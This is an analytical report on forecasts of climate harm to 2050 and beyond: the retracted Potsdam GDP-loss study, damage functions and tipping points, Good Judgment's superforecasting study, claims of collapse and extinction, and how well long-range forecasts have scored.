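Two critiques appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. One showed that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. The other argued that neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economies, so the researchers had less independent evidence than they had assumed. Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. They corrected the data and method, but *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

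According to *Nature*'s retraction notice, the corrections widened the range for mid-century losses from 11–29% to 6–31%. The 19% figure is therefore not an established result, but the retraction does not show that damage will be small. Howard and Sylvan surveyed economists, whose median estimate was a loss of only 5% at 3 °C of warming, which is more warming than is likely by 2050.

**Tipping points in damage functions.** Many economic models use a formula called a damage function to convert warming into lost output. In DICE, the loss is proportional to the square of the warming, so a 2.1% loss at 3 °C implies about 0.9% at 2 °C. The curve is smooth, so it includes no threshold temperature at which an ocean current stops or a forest dies.

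Modellers can allow for tipping by raising the whole damage curve, or by giving each simulated year a small chance of an event that permanently reduces output. Suppose such an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2050 and would reduce output by 5%. It adds 0.5% of output to the average loss, but the actual loss from the event would be either zero or 5%, so the average can make a serious risk look minor.

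Damage functions based on past weather also lack direct evidence of what the collapse of an ice sheet or major ocean current would cost, because no such collapse happened in the decades the data cover. This supports the criticism in *Recalibrating Climate Risk* that such models understate the danger, but it does not provide a better estimate.

### What superforecasters expected in 2022

In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), 51 superforecasters answered 22 questions about emissions, food, deaths from extreme weather, the Amazon, solar power and human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Good Judgment is a forecasting company that grew out of a research project funded by US intelligence. The Forethought Foundation commissioned the study in connection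 with William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, according to *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*.

The forecasters gave probabilities for ranges of outcomes and explained their reasoning. Halfway through, ten subject experts commented on the forecasts and suggested further evidence. The forecasters could then change their answers. A separate "red team", which made no forecasts, looked for weaknesses in the arguments. Good Judgment then combined the individual probabilities. The forecasters made 1,377 forecasts and wrote 1,821 extended comments.

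The forecasts of deaths are for yearly averages over 2041–2050. The table shows the main probabilities:

| Subject | Earlier figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Heat deaths | 307,846 in 2019 | 20% for 300,000–400,000, 33% for 400,000–500,000, 17% for over 600,000 |
| Flood deaths | 6,179 in 2020 | 75% for staying within the historical range |
| Storm deaths | 1,723 in 2020 | 25% for under 5,000, 57% for 5,000–20,000, 3% for 80,000 or more |
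| Drought deaths | 45 in 2020 | 52% for under 5,000, 26% for 5,000–40,000 |

The superforecasters were predicting total heat deaths at all ages, so their figures are not directly comparable with the WHO's estimates. The WHO's 95,000 heat deaths in 2050 are extra deaths among people over 65. One forecaster calculated that population growth alone would raise the 2019 figure to about 372,000. If the true number turns out to be 450,000, something else, such as warming or an older population, would have to explain more than half of the increase since 2019.

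The storm forecast is higher than the 2020 figure partly because a single disaster can cause most of a decade's deaths. If storms usually kill 2,000 people a year, one that kills 100,000 raises the ten-year average to about 12,000. The forecasters expected better warnings to prevent many deaths from storms and floods, but thought heat would be harder to adapt to in poor countries.

The forecasters expected cereal yields to keep rising, though some people would still end up worse off. They were less sure about food prices, and thought food could well be expensive even with higher yields. The UN's inflation-adjusted food price index was 125 in 2021. For 2050, they gave a 35% chance of 80–115, a 37% chance of 115–150 and a 22% chance of something higher.

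The death counts leave out most of the indirect harm. If a flood destroys a harvest and a child dies of hunger two months later, the database will probably not count that as a flood death. It recorded an average of only 17 drought deaths a year for 2011–2020, although the decade began with a famine in Somalia during a drought. Low forecasts for drought deaths are therefore a poor guide to how many people will die partly because of drought.

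Good Judgment's review process also missed at least one apparent misunderstanding. In a question about drought after 7 °C of warming by 2100, some forecasters seem to have answered for 7 °F, which is about 4 °C. This does not affect the 2050 answers, but it is a reason not to rely on expert review to catch every mistake. The forecasts for floods and storms usefully correct the assumption that worse weather must mean more deaths. For hunger, disease and conflict, the IPCC's evidence is more relevant than the forecasts.

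### How much of the harm before 2050 could come from tipping?

Nobody seems to have calculated how much of the expected harm by 2050 would come from tipping points. The WHO's models exclude sudden changes in the climate or in society, and most damage functions have no thresholds. But the speeds of the various tipping systems allow a rough judgement.

The loss of coral reefs could do more harm by 2050 than any other tipping point, because reefs change within years and many are already dying. It would mainly hurt people who depend on reefs for food, tourism or protection from waves. The IPCC has high confidence that coastal communities relying on ecosystems for protection may reach the limits of adaptation well before 2100, even at low levels of warming. For some reef-dependent communities, reef loss could cause most of the climate damage they suffer by mid-century.

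The ice sheets change too slowly to have a comparable effect worldwide by 2050. Bamber and colleagues' central estimate is 30 centimetres of sea level rise by then, with a 90% range that extends up to 49. Even if tipping explained the whole difference, it would add only 19 centimetres. On the IPCC's figures, that would increase the number of people at risk from a once-in-a-century flood by roughly a quarter of today's total. This would be a serious problem for coastal cities, but far smaller than the metres of rise people often associate with a collapsing ice sheet.

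The IPCC projects that under intermediate emissions, thawing permafrost would also affect more than 1,200 Arctic settlements and 36,000 buildings by 2050. Much of the damage would come from gradual thaw, which can happen without crossing a tipping point. Carbon from abrupt thaw and a dying Amazon would add little to global temperatures by then, although fires and lost rainfall could do great harm in South America.

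The AMOC is less predictable. It is very unlikely to shut down completely by 2050, but if deep mixing south of Greenland stops, the northern Atlantic could cool and Europe's weather could be disrupted around that time. Apart from that, most of the harm to people before 2050 will probably come from heat, drought, floods and storms that worsen without any large system tipping.

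## Does the science support forecasts of societal collapse or human extinction?

The evidence does not support predicting a worldwide collapse of society by 2040 or 2050, and it makes human extinction look very unlikely, but it is too thin to rule out a collapse later. The harms the IPCC projects fall far short of the widely read claims that climate change could end civilisation by 2050, that society is on course to collapse around 2040, or that warming will kill billions. None of these claims is a forecast in the document it comes from.

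People often misunderstand each other because they use "collapse", "catastrophe" and "extinction" interchangeably. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as the break-up or failure of states, together with a fast and lasting loss of capital and of the features that made the society recognisable.

| Outcome | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse | States break up or fail, with fast and lasting losses | No fixed number |
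| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Over 830 million |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | All 8.3 billion |

The 10% threshold comes from a forecasting tournament, while Kemp and colleagues use 25%. A state can collapse without a global catastrophe, as Somalia did in 1991. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within a few years, yet most of its kingdoms survived. Extinction is far more extreme than state collapse or mass death, since a disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave more than eight million people alive.

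### The end of civilisation by 2050

The 2050 claim comes from *Existential climate-related security risk* (Spratt and Dunlop, 2019), a policy paper by Breakthrough, an Australian climate think tank. It describes a hypothetical world 3 °C warmer by mid-century, in which crop yields have fallen by a fifth, more than a billion people have left the tropics, and residents have abandoned large parts of cities such as Jakarta and Shanghai. The Center for Climate & Security's *Report from Down Under* (2019) correctly presented this as a scenario, which militaries often use to anticipate risks. India Environment Portal's *Existential climate-related security risk* (2019) called it a "grim forecast" in which civilisation could end by 2050.

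Spratt and Dunlop start from a published projection of 2.4 °C of warming in 2050, then add 0.6 °C for feedbacks that they think models understate. The total of 3 °C is half a degree above the top of the IPCC's very likely range for the intermediate scenario. They say 3 °C is far from extreme, because the study behind their starting figure gives a 5% chance of exceeding 3.5–4 °C by 2050.

The scenario also overstates some impacts. It has 55% of the world's people facing more than 20 days a year of lethal heat "beyond the threshold of human survivability". One of the paper's sources, a 2017 study by Mora and colleagues, found that about 30% of people already lived with that many days of "deadly" heat around the year 2000. The study's threshold marks conditions in which some people have died, rather than the limit of what humans can survive.

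"For pragmatic reasons", Spratt and Dunlop took the social consequences in their paper from a 2007 report by American national-security figures instead of working them out from the climate. Their statement that there is a high likelihood of civilisation ending refers to unspecified "high-end scenarios" and cites a 2018 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies threats to humanity. The climate chapter of the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) says that warming above 3 °C would make regions uninhabitable and displace large numbers of people, but gives no probability.

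Spratt and Dunlop argue that planners should study unprecedented possibilities because probabilities are of little use for such risks. That is a reasonable use of a scenario, but they also call theirs "probable", and nothing in the paper supports that claim.

Some of their criticism of the IPCC has held up better. They complained that its reports put numbers on moderate outcomes but describe the worst ones only in words, so readers remember the moderate ones. They also expected the world to reach 1.5 °C around 2030, which now looks about right. The IPCC's central estimate at the time was a decade later.

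### Collapse around 2040

The 2040 claim goes back to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller based on World3, a computer model that links world population, food, industry, resources and pollution. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four World3 scenarios with real data. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington explains that a "collapse" in World3 means that later generations are much worse off than earlier ones, not that humanity dies out.

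| Scenario | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse from scarce resources |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast innovation | Moderate decline |
| Stabilised world | Priorities shift from consumption to health, education and cleaner technology | No collapse |

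The data fitted the second and third scenarios best and the fourth worst. But the second and third diverge clearly only after 2020, and Herrington's data ended before then, so the fit can't show which of the two will come true. Herrington acknowledged this and concluded only that growth would probably stop within two decades. News reports turned that conclusion into a forecast of collapse around 2040.

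Even the weaker conclusion depends on the choice of scenarios. Growth stops in all four, so a scenario of continued growth could not have been the best fit. The best fit has also changed. In earlier comparisons, the last of them in 2014, it was the original business-as-usual scenario, although those comparisons used the 1972 version of the model and Herrington used the 2004 version.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's inputs to match the data more closely and still found overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. This is closer to a real forecast, and it can be checked by the mid-2030s. But the data so far cover years of growth, so matching them more closely does not test the equations that turn growth into decline. World3 also does not represent individual countries or temperatures, and it counts greenhouse gases as one part of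 general pollution, so it provides almost no information about climate tipping points.

### Billions of deaths and half of GDP

The most quoted mortality figures come from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for people who assess risks for insurers and pension funds. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, a report the IFoA produced with the University of Exeter, propose a scale for rating global risks:

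| Rating | Deaths | Loss of GDP | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Over 80 million | 1% or more | Below 1.5 °C |
| Severe | Over 400 million | 5% or more | 1.5 °C after an overshoot |
| Decimation | Over 800 million | 10% or more | Limited to 2 °C |
| Catastrophic | Over 2 billion | 25% or more | 2 °C or more |
| Extreme | Over 4 billion | 50% or more | 3 °C or more |

The table's columns are separate scales, so the "catastrophic" row does not mean that 2 °C of warming by 2050, roughly what current policies imply, would kill two billion people. Trust and colleagues say that catastrophic warming need not bring catastrophic deaths or economic losses straight away. They call the table a way of ranking impacts, "not a prediction or central scenario". They did not rate the risk of mass death because they found so little research on it. At the WHO's estimate of 250,000 extra deaths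 a year, which leaves out many causes, it would take 320 years to reach the death toll in even the lowest row.

IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* web page warns that the world "could face a 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090". The figure comes from a reverse stress test, in which an insurer asks what would ruin it and works backwards. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method does not model individual harms such as floods or failed harvests. It assumes that people cannot adapt beyond some level of warming. The paper's curves reach a loss of nearly 100% of GDP at 4 or 5 °C of warming.

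A simplified version shows how much the estimated loss depends on that assumption. Suppose losses follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 1% of GDP at 1 °C of warming to 99% at a chosen temperature of ruin. At 2.7 °C, the loss is 65% if ruin comes at 4 °C, 33% if it comes at 5 °C, and 19% if it comes at 6 °C. No economy has been through such warming, so nobody can check which temperature of ruin is right.

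Other numbers in the 2025 report now look less reliable. Its economic risk rating cites a 19% loss of GDP by 2050, from the Potsdam paper that *Nature* has since retracted. The report also rated warming of 3 °C by 2050 as "possible to likely", a 40–90% chance on its own scale. A year later, *Parasol Lost* called this a low-probability scenario that would need both a very sensitive climate and a further acceleration of warming. Breakthrough's 2050 scenario also starts from 3 °C of warming by 2050.

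The actuaries' approach makes more sense as a way to decide how much risk to accept. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, had already suggested a similar approach to emissions, starting with agreement on an acceptable chance of the worst outcome. The insurers' standard would be far too lax for a whole civilisation, since a 0.5% chance of ruin each year adds up to 31% over 75 years. The 1-in-10,000 standard that Trust and colleagues quote for nuclear facilities would give 0.7% over the same period.

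Trust and colleagues also advise starting from the highest estimate of economic loss and lowering it only when evidence shows it is too high. This is a cautious way to set a reserve, but it will usually make a forecast too pessimistic.

### The case for taking the worst outcomes seriously

Kemp and colleagues give no probability of collapse or extinction. They argue that researchers have dangerously neglected both, and describe several ways climate change could contribute to them.

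The first is **food failure**. A study they cite estimated the chance that the world's four largest maize exporters all lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year. That chance is close to zero today, but unless breeders make maize more heat-tolerant, it rises to 7% a year at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. In such a year, importing countries could not make up the shortfall by switching exporters.

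Hunger and heat could also contribute to conflict. Under high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, up from about 30 million now. These places would include parts of two nuclear-armed countries.

Simultaneous shocks are the hardest route to study. Suppose a harvest failure, a financial crisis and a regional war each have a 5% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, all three coincide about once in 8,000 years. Now suppose that one year in ten is unusually hot, and that each shock has a 40% chance in a hot year and about a 1% chance in any other. Each shock still has about a 5% chance overall, but all three coincide about once in 156 years, an increase that studying each risk separately would miss.

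Climate change could also leave societies too weak to recover from a disaster it did not cause, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Kemp and colleagues add that climate change contributed to the collapse of several earlier societies. These cases show that such collapses can happen, but the societies were regional and much poorer than most countries today. Modern trade can spread a crisis, but it can also bring food to a country whose harvest has failed. Nobody has shown how large a shock would have to be before trade did more harm than good.

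### The published replies

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study these outcomes but deny that the outcomes are neglected. They argue that both the IPCC and public debate already put too much weight on catastrophic scenarios, such as RCP8.5, the predecessor of today's very high emissions scenario. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintain that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

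Both sides have a point, because they are counting different kinds of research. Many studies have used very high emissions scenarios, but most of them examine physical changes or one kind of harm at a time. Kemp and colleagues ask what warming of 3 °C or more would do to whole societies, which few researchers have studied. Even a large number of studies on crop yields under RCP8.5, for example, would not show whether governments would survive the resulting food shortages.

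Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support research on extreme climate risks but fear that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting. They also want communities to help design solutions. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, see no conflict between democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks. The worry about hopelessness is a good reason for scientists to present such findings carefully, but it is not evidence of how likely a collapse is.

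### Why extinction looks very unlikely

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. His term covers any collapse from which humanity never recovers, as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. He found no convincing way for warming to kill everyone. He argues that even with 20 °C of warming, some coasts and highlands would stay cool enough to live in. His estimate therefore seems to be mostly an allowance for something scientists may have missed.

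John Halstead's estimates are lower still. In a long 2022 report, written as research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he built several models of extinction caused directly by warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Three of his arguments matter most:

- Under current policies he expects warming of about 2.7 °C, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C.
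- A runaway greenhouse effect would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, about seven times today's, and the recoverable fossil fuels are not enough to reach it.
- The Earth has been 17 °C or more warmer than now several times without such a runaway.

Halstead also considered indirect effects of climate change, mainly a war between major powers. His best guess for the resulting existential risk was again about 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

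Warm periods in the distant past are good evidence that climate change won't make the planet uninhabitable. They are weaker evidence about how civilisation would fare, because there were no farms or cities then and most of the warming was slower. Halstead himself links some much earlier episodes of climate change to ecological disaster, though he thinks the conditions that made them so deadly no longer apply.

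His estimate for war is much weaker than his estimate for direct extinction, and he admits that many of its inputs have essentially no research behind them. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is also a personal judgement, meant only to give the right order of magnitude. The two estimates differ by a factor of up to 100, and no available evidence can settle which is closer to the truth.

Neither figure measures the risk of a collapse that humanity recovers from. If climate change destroyed most states and killed a billion people, but people rebuilt over the following centuries, neither Ord nor Halstead would count it as an existential catastrophe. Halstead was also asking where extra effort would do the most good, and he still ranks climate change among the world's most important problems.

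### What Good Judgment's 1% means

The superforecasting study described in the previous section also included two questions about extinction. Good Judgment reports a combined probability of 1% that climate change will be a cause of human extinction by 2100, and 3% by 2300. Climate change counts as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if it was not sufficient on its own. For example, it would count if climate change led to a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened, and the war killed everyone.

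The forecasters disagreed widely, which the combined figures don't show. For 2100, nearly all of them answered between 0 and 1%, and one answered 10%. The median within the low group was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000, and the headline figure is 1,800 times as high.

The 2300 question shows how this can happen. Of 26 forecasters, 21 answered between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.05%. Four answered between 2 and 5%, and one answered 55%. If the low group averaged 0.05% and the four averaged 3.5%, the mean of all 26 would be 2.7%, close to the published 3%. Without the 55% answer, it would be 0.6%. Good Judgment does not explain how it combined the answers, but the published figure may largely reflect one person's opinion.

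The answer of 10% would add only about 0.4 percentage points to a mean of 26 forecasts, so rounding may also have raised the figure for 2100. Anyone who wanted to enter a tiny risk in whole percentages had to choose between 0 and 1%. Good Judgment calls its low median a "decimal" forecast, which suggests that some forecasters gave more precise numbers in their comments than in their official answers.

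The answers suggest that most of the group thought the risk was tiny and a few strongly disagreed. The 1% therefore doesn't mean that a typical superforecaster saw a 1 in 100 chance. The median isn't necessarily a better number, because it would stay the same if the answer of 10% had been 90%.

One forecaster showed the reasoning behind a middle position by adding up the indirect routes:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Chance | Share that needs climate change | Contribution |
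|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.010% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.010% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.010% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.010% |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown causes | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,000 |

Every input is a guess, and some greatly affect the total. If climate change were necessary in 10% of the AI cases instead of 1%, the total would nearly triple, to about 1 in 720. The table is still useful for checking the headline. Its causes add up to a 1.4% chance of extinction, so climate change would have to be necessary in about 70% of all the cases for the climate-related chance to reach 1%.

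The forecasters gave low numbers mostly because they thought some people would probably survive even a terrible disaster. They argued that people already live in very different climates and that some regions will stay habitable. One imagined 50,000 to 100,000 people surviving through extraordinary measures. Some expected humans to be living on other planets by 2100, which is a much weaker reason for confidence.

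Those who were more worried mentioned war fought with engineered diseases, a cascade of collapsing ecosystems, and societies too weakened to survive some other disaster. A few relied on claims that conflict with the assessed science, for example that 5 °C of warming is quite plausible even under moderate emissions.

Several forecasters thought societal collapse was far more likely than extinction, but Good Judgment did not ask them to estimate the probability of collapse. The 1% figure therefore does not measure that risk, which could be much higher.

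### What the IPCC's silence means

The IPCC has not estimated the probability of worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. It has assessed many factors that could together contribute to such outcomes, including crop failure, water scarcity, displacement, conflict and the limits of adaptation. It also discusses unlikely but very damaging physical changes, such as the rapid loss of ice sheets.

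The IPCC has given no probability of societal collapse, mainly because it has very little published research on the subject to assess. The lack of an estimate would be reassuring only if the IPCC would probably have given one had the danger been real. Suppose someone puts the chance of a collapse this century at 5%, and thinks the IPCC would give no probability in 99% of cases where the risk is negligible and 95% of cases where a collapse is coming, because the research is missing in both. Learning that the IPCC has given no probability should then lower their estimate only to 4.8%.

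By the same reasoning, the lack of coverage of societal collapse does not suggest that scientists are hiding something. The IPCC's next full assessment can cover this risk only if researchers study it first.

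## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

The IPCC gives no probability of societal collapse, so anyone who wants one has to rely on forecasters' judgement. How far to trust that judgement depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. Climate scientists have a good record of projecting global average temperature decades ahead, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting global catastrophes or when climate thresholds will be crossed.

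### Five decades of temperature projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They compared the warming each one projected after its publication with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. For ten of the 17, uncertainty in the data could explain the difference between the two trends. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little.

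A climate projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because modellers gave the model the wrong future emissions. To separate these two errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming in each projection with its forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

The climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection shows the effect of this correction. Its middle scenario had about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because of methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received, which is within the uncertainty. The correction allows a fair test of Hansen's physics, but a planner in 1988 had only the uncorrected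 projection, so the uncorrected score of ten out of 17 is more relevant for judging dated forecasts.

Luck also contributed to some of the early successes. Several models from the 1970s had two errors that partly cancelled out. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made their projections too hot, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool.

The test ended before the record warmth that began in 2023. As a rough update, warming was about 1.1 °C in 2017, and at 0.2 °C per decade it would have reached about 1.3 °C by now. UNEP estimates around 1.4 °C. The recent heat makes the projections that ran too warm look slightly better and those that ran too cool slightly worse, but it does not overturn the result.

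An error of a tenth of a degree matters more when forecasting the date of crossing a threshold than when forecasting temperature. In 2018, the IPCC gave a date for crossing 1.5 °C that now looks about a decade too late, partly because estimates of past warming have since risen.

### Ice-free summers that did not arrive

Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice remains in September, the month of the yearly minimum. After a record low in 2007, the NASA scientist Jay Zwally said the ocean could be nearly ice-free by the end of summer 2012, and the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski projected 2013. After another record low in 2012, Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University expected the summer ice to disappear by 2015 or 2016.

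About 3.4 million square kilometres of Arctic sea ice remained at the summer minimum in 2012, and no later summer up to 2025 had less. The ice had shrunk faster than most climate models simulated. In 2021 the IPCC judged it likely that the Arctic would be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050.

The early dates relied heavily on a short period of rapid loss. If 4.5 million square kilometres of ice remain and 0.08 million are lost each year, roughly the long-term trend, the ice falls to the 1 million threshold in 44 years. At 0.2 million a year, it takes less than 18. A few warm or stormy summers are enough to make the faster rate look like a lasting trend.

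Global temperature is easier to forecast than the date of a tipping point because regional weather largely cancels out in the average, the ocean damps sudden swings, and warming is roughly proportional to forcing. Small errors in temperature also produce large errors in dates, since the error in years is the temperature error divided by the rate of warming. At 0.2 °C per decade, an error of 0.1 °C shifts the date a threshold is crossed by five years. Greenland's estimated threshold has a range of 2.6 °C, and warming by that much would take 130 years at the same rate.

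The Arctic forecasters had an easier task than anyone predicting when a tipping point will be crossed. Their threshold was set by convention, so they knew exactly where it was, and daily satellite measurements showed how far the ice was from it.

### The tournament on existential risk

The largest collection of forecasts about global catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations.

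The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these medians:

| Group | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. These are chances of catastrophe from any cause, so quoting them as climate forecasts is a mistake. A summary by Hadshar and the institute breaks down the superforecasters' answers by cause, and climate change is not among the causes:

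| Cause | Superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Natural and engineered diseases | 1.8% |
| Causes unrelated to human activity | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 9.05% |

The separate causes add up to about 8%, roughly one percentage point short of the total. That gap is not a reliable estimate of the climate risk, because medians of different questions need not add up, and the disease figure comes from a separate survey after the tournament. A nuclear war that climate change helped to start would also count under nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 3.85%.

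The experts were not a representative sample of specialists. According to comments beneath the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction risks. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 is very unlikely to embarrass the person who made it.

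### How the first answers scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But they made some large mistakes:

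| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |
| Gold-level AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | Happened | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |

The errors on clean technology matter for climate forecasts because pathways that lower temperatures after an overshoot need very large amounts of carbon removal. Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on both technologies but more accurate on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

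Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. This is less damning than it sounds, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change does well on both, but would give no warning of a catastrophe.

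The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about risks by 2100, so the accuracy scores are no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 9% to the experts' 20%. A modest link could still exist, because the sample was only 38 questions over three years and the participants were similarly skilled.

Good Judgment's 2022 climate study also included questions about 2023, and three of them show how uneven short-range accuracy can be.

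- **Emissions:** One superforecaster expected about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, then a change of up to 2% either way, which gives 36.3–37.7 billion for 2023. Later data put the total at about 37.8 billion, so the range was nearly right, and revisions to the data are larger than the miss.
- **Cereal yields:** The group's baseline was 4.1–4.25 tonnes per hectare. The outcome was about 4.2, despite the war in Ukraine and high fertiliser prices.
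- **Solar power:** The measure was the midpoint of a cost range published by the financial firm Lazard, which stood at $35.50 per megawatt-hour in 2021. One forecaster thought a fall to $28.50 much more likely than a rise above $37. Lazard's 2023 range was $24–96, a midpoint of $60.

Yields and emissions stayed near their trends, and forecasters do best when that happens. The solar forecast failed partly because Lazard's cost range widened so much that its midpoint rose far more than the cost of the cheapest projects. These results are only a weak test of the same group's forecasts for 2050.

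### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Very few researchers have waited decades to score predictions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, revisited forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

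| Subject | Share of cases that changed within 25 years | Experts' error | Other forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome over all three periods, so lower is better. Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate than other well-educated forecasters. They didn't achieve this by giving everything a low probability. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and errors on borders grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons.

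This is evidence that people can forecast some political changes decades ahead. On both subjects, forecasters beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. But the study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs and describe the period as placid.

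Expertise helps in forecasting nuclear proliferation because a country usually needs years of visible preparation to build a bomb. It can also help in forecasting crop yields and coastal populations, because they change slowly. A chain of failed harvests, export bans and wars seems more like the border questions, where expertise did not help, and it has far fewer precedents.

### What a track record shows about rare events

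The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear war by 2022. On average, proliferation experts gave 11% and the others gave 18%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts' error would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. A single event would have reversed the ranking without changing anyone's reasoning in 1997.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose the tournament's two median risk estimates are spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. The chance of getting through the first ten years without a global catastrophe is then 98.8% if the true risk is 9%, and 97.2% if it is 20%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would give the lower one a probability of 50.4% after ten such years.

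Researchers can test forecasts of small probabilities by pooling many unrelated events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is about a 37% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each event is 3%, the chance that none will happen is only about 5%. Researchers could therefore use a hundred such questions, or preferably several hundred, to identify a forecaster who badly underestimates small risks. Global catastrophes are too rare for this, so the questions would have to be about smaller events such as bank failures or local floods. Skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to global catastrophes, and the test questions in expert elicitations have a similar limitation.

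Questions about earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as simultaneous crop failures in several exporting countries, might help, but only if people agreed on what the answers implied. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a later project on AI risk, in which 22 participants looked for questions about the years to 2030 that could settle their disagreement. One group put the risk at 25% and the other at 0.1%, and they expected the best question to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Climate forecasters may do better because they can agree on how to measure a harvest, but nobody seems to have tried.

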